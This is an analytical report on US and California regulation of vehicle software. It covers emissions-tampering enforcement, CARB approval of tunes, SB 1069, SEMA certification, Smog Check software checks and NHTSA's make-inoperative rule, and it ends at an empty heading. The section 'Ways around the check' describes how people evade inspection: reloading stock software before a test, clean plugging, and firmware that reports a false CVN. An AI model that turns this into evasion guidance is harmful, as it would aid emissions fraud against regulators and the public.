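For decades the federal government treated vehicle emissions tampering as a civil matter. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) explained that the vehicle part of the Clean Air Act contains no criminal penalties. Prosecutors later turned to a different part of the Act, section 113(c)(2)(C), which makes it a crime to tamper with "any monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed" under the Act. They argued that on-board diagnostics are such a device. Under that reading, reprogramming the diagnostics is a crime, although removing a filter is still only a civil violation.

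Tracy Coiteux's case tested this theory. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) describes evidence that she and her husband routinely told their company's employees to strip pollution controls from customers' diesel trucks and alter diagnostics. In May 2024 a jury convicted her of conspiracy and eleven violations of the Act. The court sentenced her to four years' probation and a $10,000 fine, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ, EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA*.

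Her lawyers, Bourelly, George and colleagues (2025), argued in *Appellant's Opening Brief* to the Ninth Circuit that the diagnostic system is not a device "required to be maintained", because the Act requires manufacturers to install it but does not require anyone to keep it working. EPA's career lawyers disagreed. In an internal memo quoted by CBS News in *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, they wrote that the law requires maintenance of the software in "multiple respects" and that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use.

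Both readings are plausible. The defence can point out that a duty to maintain a device differs from a ban on disabling it, since the Act plainly contains the ban. The agency's reading fits the law's purpose better, because diagnostics can't do what Congress wanted if nobody has to keep them working.

The Justice Department settled the matter for the time being without a ruling from the appeals court. On January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases and bring no new ones, adopting the theory that these violations are civil offences only. Publicly, the department called the change a use of its enforcement discretion and said it wanted to avoid "overcriminalization". The order affected more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations, according to CBS News. EPA's new head of enforcement, Jeffrey Hall, also told staff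 to stop criminal work on tampering with emissions software.

The government then dropped the Coiteux case while her appeal was pending. NACDL's *United States v. Coiteux et al*, an entry in the defence lawyers' association's case tracker, lists the case as dismissed with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer at the department, told CBS that Blanche's memo was in effect a "confession of error" about a case the government had won at trial. He questioned whether the department had applied its usual rigorous standards before deciding.

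Companies that had already accepted punishment also benefited. On March 12, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The government did not oppose the request for this relief, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company.

Prosecutors can still charge other crimes that accompany tampering. In a case in Washington state against John Wesley Owens and others, a defence filing said the government planned to drop the Clean Air Act charges but continue to allege smuggling. Within a month of the announcement, the Eighth Circuit upheld a tampering conviction. The defendant had not challenged that conviction under the Clean Air Act and also faced unrelated charges.

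The new policy also gives limited protection to anyone who alters diagnostics now. The limitation period is five years, so prosecutors could bring charges until late 2031 over changes a tuner makes in late 2026. The next administration takes office in January 2029 and could return to the old theory.

### The repair guidance and the "Freedom to Fix"

EPA turned to repairs next, beginning with farm machinery. Some manufacturers had refused to help independent mechanics override emission controls during repairs, arguing that this would be tampering. In its *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control* (2026), dated January 30 and announced in early February, EPA told makers of off-road diesel engines that they had misread the law. A mechanic may take an engine out of its certified configuration for a repair if she restores that configuration before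 the engine returns to service.

The letter also explains how software can enforce that condition. A manufacturer can design an override that ends automatically after the time needed for the repair. If the original fault is still there, the engine returns to its restricted state. This lets a farmer finish a repair without giving her a permanent way to switch off the controls.

On June 29, President Trump extended the theme to all vehicles by signing a memorandum on the "Freedom to Fix". He said he had noticed that "they were arresting people for fixing their car" (Marquette, 2026, *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars*). That is a poor description of the Coiteux case, in which a business removed working emissions controls from customers' trucks.

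The memorandum directed EPA to explain within 30 days how people may repair their own emissions systems, to speed up the testing of aftermarket parts, and to consider giving low priority to civil cases against individuals who try in good faith to restore their vehicles to their original configuration. It also criticised California's approval process as slow and costly, and described it as the only one that counted under the Clean Air Act. Arnold & Porter pointed out that this description overlooked EPA's own certification programme for car and light truck parts.

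EPA responded on July 1 with a guidance letter for road vehicles and, separately, recognised a trade association's programme for testing aftermarket parts. The letter repeated the reasoning of the farm guidance and listed manufacturers' existing duties. They must publish emissions-related service information on the web, sell their diagnostic tools to interested parties, and give toolmakers the information needed to build equipment that reprograms control units, but they do not have to disclose their software code. The letter therefore helps someone who wants to reload an official calibration, but not someone who wants to write a new one.

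Trump also pardoned people convicted of tampering with diagnostics. In November 2025 he pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming diesel mechanic who had served seven months in prison, and he pardoned others around the start of July 2026. A pardon removes the legal consequences of a past conviction but does not make the same conduct lawful for anyone else.

In its July 1 press release, EPA (2026) stated that its actions "do not change the law". Both parts of section 203(a)(3) remain in force, as does the civil penalty for each vehicle or device. The July letter does not replace the 2020 policy, so the exception for diagnostics apparently still stands. State bans also still apply, and many states are increasing enforcement, according to National Law Review. It also noted that staff cuts at the Justice Department and fewer referrals from EPA may have reduced civil court cases in 2025. For an owner, the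 same conduct is illegal as in 2025, but the federal government is probably less likely to act.

### Power limits when diesel exhaust fluid runs out

EPA has also proposed changing what manufacturers must include in vehicle software. Most modern diesel trucks need diesel exhaust fluid, a urea solution, for their catalysts. If the tank runs dry or the system has a fault, the software reduces the engine's power or the truck's speed until someone fixes the problem. Regulators call this restriction, which delete tunes suppress, an inducement because it induces the driver to refill the tank.

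In its 2023 rule for heavy engines, EPA described a schedule of power limits that manufacturers could use to show that drivers were reasonably likely to keep the tank filled, as DieselNet explains. Truckers and farmers complained that the limits left them stranded. The older limits could hold a heavy truck to 5 miles per hour after only four hours of a fault. Under guidance from August 2025, the reductions come much later, according to Overdrive's *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks*:

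| Time since the fault began | Limit on a heavy truck |
|---|---|
| 650 miles or 10 hours | 15 percent less torque |
| 4,200 miles or 80 hours | 30 percent less torque |
| 8,400 miles or 160 hours | 25 miles per hour |

On July 14, 2026, EPA proposed to end the requirement for power and speed limits in new diesel road vehicles and off-road machines. Their software would give visible or audible warnings instead (EPA, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties*, 2026). The audible warnings would last 90 seconds and repeat on a schedule that depends on the fault. Manufacturers could keep the existing limits through model year 2028, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman.

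EPA says the proposal responds to operators' complaints about lost time and productivity. Milder software could also reduce tampering, because a driver whose dosing system fails has less reason to buy a delete tune if she can finish the journey and book a repair.

Environmental groups expect the opposite. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), the Natural Resources Defense Council and seven other organisations argued that the power limits are the main reason drivers keep the catalyst working, and that removing them would encourage both neglect and tampering. They also objected that EPA had not estimated the extra pollution. Their own models produced these totals for heavy road vehicles:

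| Share of vehicles running without fluid | Extra nitrogen oxides (million US tons) | Premature deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.4 to 4.3 | 16,200 to 37,300 |
| 10 percent | 12.2 to 21.4 | 81,000 to 186,500 |
| 20 percent | 23.8 to 42.0 | 156,000 to 347,000 |

The opponents' totals cover 2027 to 2055, except the tonnages for 2 and 10 percent, which stop at 2050. The lower tonnages are based on the assumption that an engine without fluid emits 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour, and the higher ones on 7 grams. These rates are 20 and 35 times the current standard of 0.2 grams. Even the smallest estimate is about four times the 570,000 tons that EPA attributed to altered diesel pickups.

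The shares of 2, 10 and 20 percent are assumptions. The extra pollution rises almost in proportion to them, so the result depends mostly on how many drivers would ignore a warning, which the models do not predict. Drivers would have some incentive to ignore it. By the opponents' figures, a $3.50 gallon of fluid treats about 50 gallons of diesel, or 7 cents per gallon of fuel. If a truck burned 15,000 gallons of diesel a year, for example, its owner would save $1,050 by running it without fluid. That is probably not worth the legal risk for a large fleet with regular inspections, but an owner-driver with a faulty dosing system would also avoid the repair bill.

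EPA is also considering guidance that would let manufacturers make the same change to engines already in use. A manufacturer could then remove a truck's power limit through an official update, while an owner who made the identical change could still face a tampering claim. That distinction is defensible, since the manufacturer answers to EPA for the whole fleet and can leave the rest of the emission controls intact.

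The proposal is not yet law. EPA scheduled hearings for July 29 and 30 and accepted comments until late August. The engine makers' association urged the agency to finish by the end of the year, according to Clean Trucking's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements*. On November 16, fleets were still waiting for a final rule, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026). FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) reported that manufacturers were still planning around "down-to-the-wire" rules on November 24.

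## Approving aftermarket tunes and checking for them at inspection

California comes closest to having a street-legal rule for vehicle software. Section 27156 of its Vehicle Code bans products that alter a car's pollution controls. CARB, the state's air regulator, can exempt a tune by issuing an executive order, a numbered approval of one product for named vehicles. Since July 2021, the state's inspection stations have failed cars that run unapproved software.

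Suppose a small company has written its first tune, which adds 20 horsepower to a 2017 petrol coupe with a V8 engine. The tune leaves all the emission controls in place, and buyers load it through the diagnostic port. The company needs an executive order to sell the tune in California.

### Applying to CARB

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted its *Procedures for Exemption of Add-On and Modified Part(s)* in June 2021. Under the near-final text, any entity with "design control" over a part counts as its manufacturer and may apply for an exemption. CARB's 2023 amendments added electric conversions and did not change the rules for tunes.

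The company applies under Category III, which covers new engine calibrations and devices that modify a control unit's signals. If the tune worked only with another part, such as a new air intake, the application would go into a catch-all category, and CARB would decide which tests to require.

The company has to describe what it changed, including the fuel tables, the spark timing, the transmission's shift points and any settings buyers can adjust. It also signs a statement that the tune will not raise emissions above the car's certification standards or keep the diagnostics from working as the carmaker designed them. It must submit a plan for collecting the identification number of every buyer's car, which CARB requires for any product that modifies factory engine, body or transmission software, except speedometer adjusters.

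One application covers vehicles from a single carmaker that share a class, engine layout, fuel, emission-control technology and emission standard. If the company also wrote a tune for the four-cylinder version of the coupe, it would have to apply again.

### The test car and the tests

CARB chooses a "worst case" test car from the vehicles on the application. It considers which emission standards apply, how close each model's emissions came to the limit when new, how heavily the test would load the car, and how much the tune changes. If the 2017 coupe emitted 80 percent of its limit at certification and the 2016 model emitted 50 percent, CARB is more likely to choose the 2017 car. The company may instead test a car that is more likely to pass, but the order may then cover fewer vehicles.

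An independent laboratory runs the tests on a California-certified car that has been driven at least 4,000 miles. A tune must be tested on the Federal Test Procedure, which simulates city driving and includes a cold start, and on the US06 cycle, which adds high speeds and the hard acceleration during which an altered fuel table matters most. Some cars also need a test with the air conditioning on. If these cycles do not test the part of the calibration that the company changed, CARB adds highway or steady-speed tests.

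The company must choose one of two ways to pass. It can show that the tuned car meets the emission standard after an adjustment for ageing, or it can test the car before and after installing the tune and show that no regulated pollutant rises by more than 10 percent. In this illustrative example, the limit is 0.070 grams per mile, the car emits 0.040 grams before the tune and 0.046 grams after it, and the ageing factor is 1.2:

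against the standard: 0.046 × 1.2 = 0.055 g per mile, which is below 0.070

against the baseline: 0.046 ÷ 0.040 = 1.15, a rise of 15 percent

The tune passes the first test but fails the second. A company that chose the second test can still ask CARB to accept the result, and CARB may do so if the adjusted emissions are below an existing standard for vehicles of similar weight.

The laboratory also checks the on-board diagnostics. The self-tests must finish as designed, the system must detect faults before emissions exceed set thresholds, and the car must report accurate data to a scan tool.

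Tunes with adjustable settings face a harder test because the laboratory has to set each one where it is most likely to affect emissions. A product with three mild power settings might pass, but a tuning program that lets the owner enter any number in the fuel table almost certainly would not.

CARB can ask for the car and repeat the tests itself. If the car fails there, CARB rejects the application.

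### What the executive order covers

An executive order covers the named product on the listed vehicles, but not copies the company sold before the date of the order. The company may not advertise the tune as a way to reduce emissions or present the order as CARB's endorsement. It has to supply a durable label showing the order number for the owner to stick under the bonnet. If CARB or the Smog Check programme needs the buyers' vehicle identification numbers, the company has 45 business days to provide them.

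CARB can also buy and test up to five of a manufacturer's approved products each year. These audits can include driving on the road with a portable analyser, which could reveal a tune that runs cleanly only in the laboratory. If a product fails, CARB must revoke the order approving it.

Suppose that, six months after approval, the company finds that the tune makes the engine hesitate when cold, and corrects a dozen fuel values. CARB has a short route, Category I, for renaming a product, adding part numbers or adding model years in which the vehicle has not materially changed. It requires no new tests, but the product must keep the same design, fit and function. A corrected calibration is unlikely to qualify because it differs from the one the laboratory tested. The company would probably have to file a new Category III application, even if the correction makes the exhaust cleaner.

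That rule suits a fuel tank, whose design seldom changes once production begins. Software authors usually expect to fix mistakes within days or weeks, but under the rule each fix could require another laboratory test and months of review.

### How long approval takes

The state and federal governments disagree about how long that review takes. Arnold & Porter reported that a California spokesperson put the average at 90 days. In a July 1 press release, EPA (2026) called California's process "faulty and backlogged" and said that certification took 12 to 18 months.

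Figures from the Specialty Equipment Market Association (SEMA), the trade group for makers of aftermarket parts, fall between the two. SEMA told legislators that its applications took an average of 178 days from submission to approval, that recent ones took 8 to 11 months, and that the slowest had been under review for more than 25 months. The figures are in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1069* (2026), an analysis of a bill to speed up the process. SEMA campaigned for the bill, but it says it assisted with about half of the aftermarket orders CARB issued over eight years, so its data cover a large share of cases.

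Part of the disagreement may come from when the count starts. SEMA counts from submission, while an agency may count only from the day it has a complete application. CARB's procedures also define days as business days, and 90 business days are about 126 calendar days. That is closer to SEMA's average but still does not match it. EPA gave no source for its range, and even SEMA's long-run average is only half of EPA's lower figure.

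California has tried before to shorten the wait. CARB received six extra staff and permission to charge application fees, but budget cuts later removed some of the positions, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation.

### Selling before the review ends

On September 16, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1069, which lets some manufacturers sell a part while CARB is still reviewing it. The law has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1069* (2026), limits this "conditional approval" to manufacturers that already hold at least ten executive orders, including one in the same category as the new product, so a company with its first tune does not qualify.

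The large company must submit a complete application with the laboratory's results and certify that the results meet the criteria. CARB checks only whether the application is complete and the company is eligible, and if so, it must grant conditional approval. If CARB does not decide within 30 business days, the approval takes effect once the company gives notice that it intends to sell. CARB can extend this deadline once if it receives more than 50 requests in a 30-business-day period.

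A conditional approval has the same effect as an executive order and lasts up to two years unless CARB extends it. It stays in effect if CARB later requests more data. CARB can suspend or revoke it if the company fails to produce its sales records or if the application contained materially inaccurate or misleading information. The law does not list poor retest results as a reason. It also does not expressly end a conditional approval when CARB denies the application, although it protects sales from the tampering ban only on the ground that CARB has not yet made a final decision. CARB has until July 1, 2028, to revise its procedures and could then clarify whether a denial ends the approval.

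CARB can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense if it revokes a conditional approval or the approval expires. To recall a tune, the manufacturer could send every buyer a replacement file, but many would have little reason to load one that took away the power they had paid for. Sales records would help CARB identify the cars, and inspectors could fail those that still ran the recalled version.

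SB 1069 began as a broader bill. CARB estimated that the April version would cost the agency about $7.4 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1069* (2026). The final law was a compromise between CARB and SEMA. It rewards a record of compliance, which is a sensible way to limit the risk, but it gives established companies an advantage over newcomers, who still have to wait for the full review.

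### Federal certification and the SEMA programme

Outside California, a seller can rely on the federal reasonable-basis policy, under which documented tests can protect a tune from enforcement. EPA also has a voluntary certification programme for car and light truck parts but passed over it in July 2026 without explaining why, as Arnold & Porter noted.

EPA instead endorsed SEMA Certified-Emissions, which the trade group runs from laboratories in California and Michigan. SEMA runs the carmaker's certification emissions tests on a vehicle with the product installed. For some products it accepts an engineering judgement without a test. Each certificate covers specific makes, models, years and engines, and SEMA lists certified products in a public database, according to SEMA News' *SEMA Certified-Emissions Program Earns EPA 'Reasonable Basis' Recognition*.

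EPA gave its recognition in a one-page letter. Hall (2026), EPA's head of enforcement, agreed that the testing "as described" in SEMA's materials met the criteria of the 2020 policy. He wrote that manufacturers and sellers "may ordinarily rely" on a certificate as reasonable documentation that a part does not worsen emissions. In a footnote, he reserved EPA's right to depart from the policy and to judge each case on its facts.

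The letter does not make SEMA "an alternative certification authority", although the press release described SEMA as one. A certificate is strong evidence in the seller's favour, and EPA would find it awkward to penalise someone who had honestly relied on one, but the agency could still do so.

Companies can apply for a certificate for a tune. SEMA News' *FAQ* mentions engine calibrations among the products SEMA tests and notes that they typically cost more to test than an air intake. But EPA's exception for diagnostics apparently still applies, so a certificate may not protect a tune that changes diagnostics. The certificate also does not allow sales in California, although the company can often reuse the test data there.

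SEMA estimates that the application costs $500 to $3,500 and the emissions tests cost $8,000 to $17,000 on average. If the company's V8 tune cost $15,000 to test and $1,500 to submit, the company would need to recover $16,500, or $33 a copy on 500 sales and $825 a copy on 20.

### An industry body that certifies its members' products

SEMA represents more than 6,000 businesses, including makers of the parts it certifies. It therefore has a reason to approve doubtful products, and a manufacturer that dislikes a strict result can complain to SEMA, which its dues help fund.

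SEMA replies that private bodies in medicine and engineering also assess whether products and services meet government standards. It says its methods are documented and repeatable, that its laboratories operate at a loss, and that EPA can examine any certificate. It has also completed more than 800 applications for California orders on members' behalf.

That experience is the strongest part of the reply. Under California's system, too, the manufacturer pays the laboratory, which may be SEMA's own. But CARB chooses the worst-case car, can repeat the tests and can buy approved products for audits. EPA's letter does not commit the agency to any of these checks. SEMA has also promised to defend any challenged certificate "on behalf of the member". That may reassure manufacturers, but it will make it harder for SEMA to admit a mistake. New South Wales had a similar problem with private vehicle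 certifiers and responded with compulsory insurance and repeat inspections of the cars they had passed. Regular EPA audits of certified products would serve the same purpose.

EPA has invited other qualified programmes to apply. Competition could lower prices, but it could also let manufacturers shop for the most lenient tester.

### Derive Systems

Some tuning companies have tested their software because the government required them to. In September 2018, EPA and the Department of Justice announced a settlement with Derive Systems, a Florida company that sold tuning devices and software under the brands SCT and Bully Dog. The government alleged that Derive had sold about 363,000 products designed in part to defeat emission controls (EPA, *Derive Systems Clean Air Act Settlement*, 2018). Derive denied selling defeat devices (Clinton, 2018).

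Derive agreed to pay a $300,000 penalty, about 83 cents per product, and expected to spend about $6.25 million changing how it worked in order to comply. The government set the penalty that low because the company showed that it could not afford more.

The settlement required Derive to run emissions tests and show a reasonable basis for its products. According to the Federal Register (2018), Derive also had to stop selling products that let users delete parts such as particulate filters, and to restrict certain software features to customers who completed its training and certified that their own products complied with the Clean Air Act. According to the Department of Justice, it also had to work with distributors to stop them from packaging its tuners with other companies' defeat devices.

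These terms put much of the responsibility on the company that supplied the tools, even though its customers wrote many of the tunes. Derive could comply because it controlled access to its software. The publisher of an open-source editor lacks that control because anyone can copy the program and remove restrictions on its features.

### How Smog Check identifies software

Smog Check stations identify a car's software from two items that the control unit reports through the diagnostic port. The calibration identification, or Cal ID, is the name the manufacturer gave the software. The calibration verification number, or CVN, is a checksum that the control unit calculates from its software. Changing the software changes the CVN, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications*.

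In a simplified version, a control unit adds up the entries in a table and keeps the last two digits. The entries 76, 84, 90 and 95 add up to 345, so the number is 45. If a tuner raises the first two by about a tenth, to 84 and 92, the total becomes 361 and the number becomes 61. The tuner could hide this change by lowering another entry by 16, but real control units use formulas designed to make that difficult.

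The Bureau of Automotive Repair, which runs Smog Check, has had the power to fail cars for unapproved software since July 2013. Stations began collecting the two identifiers in 2015, according to SEMA News' *California Smog Inspectors to Check for Illegally Tuned Vehicles*. The Bureau planned to start failing cars in July 2020 but did not begin until July 19, 2021. The check applies to most vehicles from model year 2000 onwards.

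The Bureau compares each car's data with data from similar vehicles and fails the car if they do not match an approved configuration, as Hedglin (2021), in *BAR-OIS Modified Software Implementation*, explained. The 2017 coupe would produce these results, using invented identifiers:

| Software in the coupe | Cal ID | CVN | Result of the software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker's calibration | V817A | 5C21 | Pass |
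| Tune with an executive order | V817T | 91E4 | Pass |
| The same tune after the owner changes one fuel value | V817T | 3B07 | Fail |
| Unapproved tune that keeps the carmaker's name | V817A | E660 | Fail |

The third car might be as clean as the second, but inspectors do not have to show that its emissions have risen, as Autoblog's *California smog check will now look for modified ECU software* (2021) noted. This makes the check quick and cheap, because a station needs only a cable and a list, but it also means an owner cannot prove at the station that her version is clean.

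An owner whose car fails must have the carmaker's software or an approved tune installed and then return for another inspection. If she believes her software is already official, she can go to a referee, who will ask for a signed dealer document confirming that the version, Cal ID and CVN are right for that car. A buyer who did not know a car had been altered can file a complaint with the Bureau. This partly addresses the carmakers' old worry about second owners, but only after the sale.

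### How many cars fail

The Bureau's annual statistics do not include a separate failure rate for altered software. Before the check began, Hedglin expected 5 to 10 cars a day to fail it statewide, or about 1,800 to 3,700 a year. Stations performed 10.46 million initial inspections with the diagnostic-based system in 2025, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025). If that forecast still held, between one in 5,700 and one in 2,900 would have failed because of altered software. The failure rate for all reasons that year was 7.78 percent, or about one in 13.

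The forecast is much lower than EPA's estimate that people had removed the emission controls from 15 percent of one class of diesel pickups. The two figures measure different things, since most cars in Smog Check are petrol cars whose owners have never considered a tune. The Bureau may also have counted only clear mismatches, to avoid failing cars with rare but official software. Without a published count, nobody outside the Bureau can tell how much illegal tuning the check has found or deterred.

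### Ways around the check

The simplest way to pass inspection with a tuned car is to reload the carmaker's software beforehand, which takes little equipment. In the forum post *Question about CVN (Calibration Verification Number) on a '05 OBKXT (A2WC522S)*, the owner of a 2005 car had heard about the new check. The owner downloaded the original program from the forum, installed it with a hobbyist's cable and software, and read the CVN with an ordinary diagnostic reader. The aim was to return the car to its stock calibration, but the same tools could put a tune back after the test.

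Reloading the original software usually resets the car's self-tests, and a car with incomplete self-tests cannot pass Smog Check. The owner therefore has to drive on the original software for a while before her appointment, which is a small inconvenience because regular inspections are two years apart.

Owners can also get a modified car through inspection at a dishonest station. In "clean plugging", an inspector connects the test equipment to a different car, or to a simulator that produces passing data. The false data can include a false CVN. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) lists 115 cases that the Bureau filed against stations and technicians in 2025 based on inspection data alone, and 92 licence revocations for that year.

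Altered firmware could also report a false CVN, as carmakers warned in 2015 when EFF proposed checksums for used cars. Faking the CVN requires changing the program itself. In a factory engine controller, that is harder than changing a fuel table, but it would be easy in an open-source controller because the owner can rewrite the code that reports the CVN.

California also tests cars at the roadside without warning, so owners have no time to reload the original software. Police officers direct randomly chosen vehicles to the Bureau's inspectors. In 2024 and 2025, about 14 percent of cars failed the roadside test within a year of a Smog Check. Among 25-year-old cars, 34 percent failed at the roadside and 15 percent at Smog Check stations. The Bureau cautions that differences in test procedures and in the cars sampled account for some of the gap, and it does not report how many failures involved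 software. The survey is voluntary, so someone with an illegal tune can decline, and the results do not affect a car's official status.

### Vehicles and places outside the system

California's exemption of newer petrol cars from regular Smog Checks also lets illegal tunes go undetected. The 2017 coupe was first due for a regular check in 2025, so an owner who bought it new and kept it could have used an unapproved tune for about eight years. Petrol cars from model years 1976 to 1999 have a different test, and electric cars and motorcycles have none.

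The exemption for newer cars does not apply to diesels. Diesels weighing up to 14,000 pounds fully loaded need inspections from the start. This is useful because, by EPA's count, owners often alter diesel pickups in their first few years. Heavier diesels fall under a separate CARB programme.

Only 29 states and Washington, D.C., have emissions inspection programmes, according to a survey in the Bureau of Automotive Repair's report. Most of those states inspect cars only in the areas with the worst air. Tennessee and Washington state have ended or suspended testing of cars, and New Hampshire has tried to end its programme. The usual diagnostic test checks whether the car's self-tests are complete and whether it has stored any fault codes. A delete tune that suppresses the codes could pass this test, but comparing the calibration verification number (CVN) would expose it.

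### What an author of free firmware could do

Suppose a single programmer, rather than a company, wrote the V8 tune and wants to give it away. CARB would define her as a manufacturer because she controls the design. By SEMA's figures, she would pay $1,500 to $3,500 for the application and $8,000 to $17,000 for the tests, a total of up to $20,500 for one group of vehicles. She would have no sales to recover the money from.

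She would also have to freeze one version of the tune, and if she corrected a mistake, she would probably have to apply again. If users could adjust the tune, the laboratory would test it at its worst settings. She could ask for a vehicle identification number before each download from her website, but an open-source licence lets anyone who has a copy pass it on without asking for one. CARB can extend an order to another distributor if the product is identical, so a second website could offer the approved file. A fork with different fuel values would need its own order.

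SB 1069 would not help her, because she has no earlier orders. EPA's voluntary programme would give her a federal certificate if she met its requirements, but the certificate would generally not cover versions that users had altered. A SEMA certificate would support distribution in the other 49 states at about the same testing cost. She could also commission the tests herself and keep the report as her reasonable basis. That would save the application fee, but EPA's letter to SEMA would not cover her.

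To satisfy CARB, a complete replacement for the factory firmware would have to reproduce the carmaker's diagnostics, including the self-tests and fault thresholds, and report a Cal ID and CVN. This is more work than writing a calibration for the factory control unit, where the carmaker's program already does most of this.

Her most realistic option is to find an established tuning company that will adopt one version, pay for the tests and apply for the order in its own name. If the company holds enough earlier orders, it could begin selling within weeks under SB 1069. She could keep publishing new versions, but a Californian who installed one would fail the next Smog Check unless the company had that version approved too.

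## US safety law and changes to brakes, steering and other controls

Federal safety law applies mainly to the companies that make, sell and repair cars, so it does not stop an owner from altering the software that controls her own brakes. The Clean Air Act's tampering ban, by contrast, applies to everyone, including a car's owner.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which set minimum requirements for brakes, lamps, seat belts and other equipment. The manufacturer certifies, on a label attached to each vehicle, that the vehicle meets every applicable standard. NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale, but it can order a recall afterwards if a vehicle fails a standard or has a safety defect.

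A company that alters a new car before its first retail sale must certify the car again for any standard its work affects, as NHTSA explained in a March 2002 letter to a business that adapts vehicles for disabled people. After that sale, nobody has to certify a modification. Tuners therefore avoid the cost of an application like California's, but a careful developer of brake software has no federal approval to apply for.

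### The make-inoperative rule

Once a customer has bought a car, the main federal limit on modifications is the make-inoperative rule, section 30122 of title 49. The U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses to "knowingly make inoperative" any equipment or design feature that a vehicle has in order to meet a safety standard.

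A repair business is anyone who offers to repair vehicles for the public for payment. NHTSA's regulations extend the term to paid customisers, even if the cars they work on need no repair. The 2002 letter added that following the owner's instructions does not exempt a business from the rule.

A business may disable safety equipment if it reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is disabled, except for testing during maintenance or repair. A mechanic can switch off a brake function to change the pads, provided she restores it before returning the car. NHTSA can also grant exemptions, and in 2001 it granted a limited one for modifications that help disabled people drive or travel.

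The rule covers only equipment that a standard requires, and the standards leave out much of what software does. For example, the brake standard for light vehicles sets stopping distances. Covington (2026), a law firm's review of the year's vehicle regulation, quotes NHTSA's view that whether an automated system brakes appropriately in a particular situation is "an independent question". A workshop could change when such a system brakes, and the car would still comply with that standard.

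The word "knowingly" caused a dispute when NHTSA made electronic stability control compulsory. SEMA, the parts makers' trade group, wanted installers to be able to assume that the system still worked if its warning light stayed off. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) rejected this, although the agency had accepted the same argument for tyre-pressure monitors. It pointed out that changing the steering ratio, for example, might impair stability control without triggering the light. A business should assume that it has disabled the system if the light comes on, or if it knows from another source that its work is likely to disable it.

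That reading is fair to workshops that make an honest mistake, but it gives them little reason to investigate. SEMA had asked NHTSA to make carmakers share the software used to calibrate stability control, so installers could adjust the system for a new suspension. NHTSA declined and expected carmakers to share information voluntarily. A workshop that can't read the calibration may not know whether its work has disabled anything.

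### Why owners are exempt

The rule binds only the businesses it lists, so it does not apply to private owners. NHTSA's lawyers have confirmed this repeatedly. Rice (1992), then the agency's chief counsel, told the maker of a device that altered the high-mounted brake light that none of the listed businesses could install it, but that owners could modify their own vehicles even if the vehicles no longer met the lighting standard.

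Rice gave the same answer for companies that own fleets and use their own workshops. A delivery company could therefore disable a safety system on all its vans in its own garage, although an independent mechanic could not legally do the same work. In 2015, Congress narrowed this freedom slightly by adding rental companies to the list of businesses that may not disable safety systems.

Both letters warned that state law might be stricter. The 2002 letter also advised owners not to make changes that would reduce their safety.

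### A file that disables stability control

NHTSA estimated in 2007 that stability control, which steadies a car that starts to spin or slide straight ahead in a curve, would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011), stability control reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55 percent for cars and 50 percent for light trucks and vans. Federal rules have required it on nearly all new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded since September 2011.

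The standard lets manufacturers fit an "ESC Off" switch, because stability control can hinder a driver trying to free a car from deep snow. The system must come back on each time the driver starts the car, except in some off-road modes. Safety groups wanted it to come back on sooner, for example at 25 miles per hour. NHTSA replied that without a convenient switch, some drivers would find their own way to disable the system permanently.

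If someone writes a file that keeps a 2018 car's stability control off after every restart and suppresses the warning light, the legal result depends on who is involved and what each of them does.

An owner does not break the make-inoperative rule by loading the file into her own car, or by later selling the car, even to a buyer who does not know that stability control is off. If state law also permits the change, it may count as a "lawful modification", and the copyright exemption would then let her bypass the software lock.

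A repair shop that loads the same file for a customer does break the rule, because it knows what the file does and expects the customer to drive the car. Suppressing the warning light would be a violation even if stability control still worked, because the standard also requires the light. The rule has no exception for a customer who promises to use the car only on a track. In 2002 the penalty was up to $5,000 per violation, and Congress has since raised it.

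It is less clear whether a company breaks the rule by selling the file for owners to install. If software is vehicle equipment, the company is an equipment manufacturer, so the rule binds it. But the rule forbids making a device inoperative, and here the customer does that. In the brake-light case, Rice objected to a listed business installing the device and did not say that selling it was illegal. The company probably complies if it only sells the file, but not if it loads the file into the customer's car remotely.

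Emissions law is much stricter than safety law about product sales, because the Clean Air Act bans selling a defeat device no matter who installs it. The make-inoperative rule has no equivalent ban, even though a file that changes stability control could kill someone the first day it is used.

An unpaid developer who posts the code is less likely than the company to break the rule, because she does not repair cars for payment and has not worked on anyone else's vehicle. NHTSA could argue that she is an equipment manufacturer, but it would still have to show that publishing code amounts to disabling the system in another person's car.

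SEMA News' *ESC Compliance Deadline Takes Effect for Aftermarket Modifications* stated that since September 2012 it had been illegal to modify a vehicle so that it no longer met the stability-control standard. This was sound advice for the businesses SEMA represents, but it does not describe the law for owners.

### Recalls of aftermarket software

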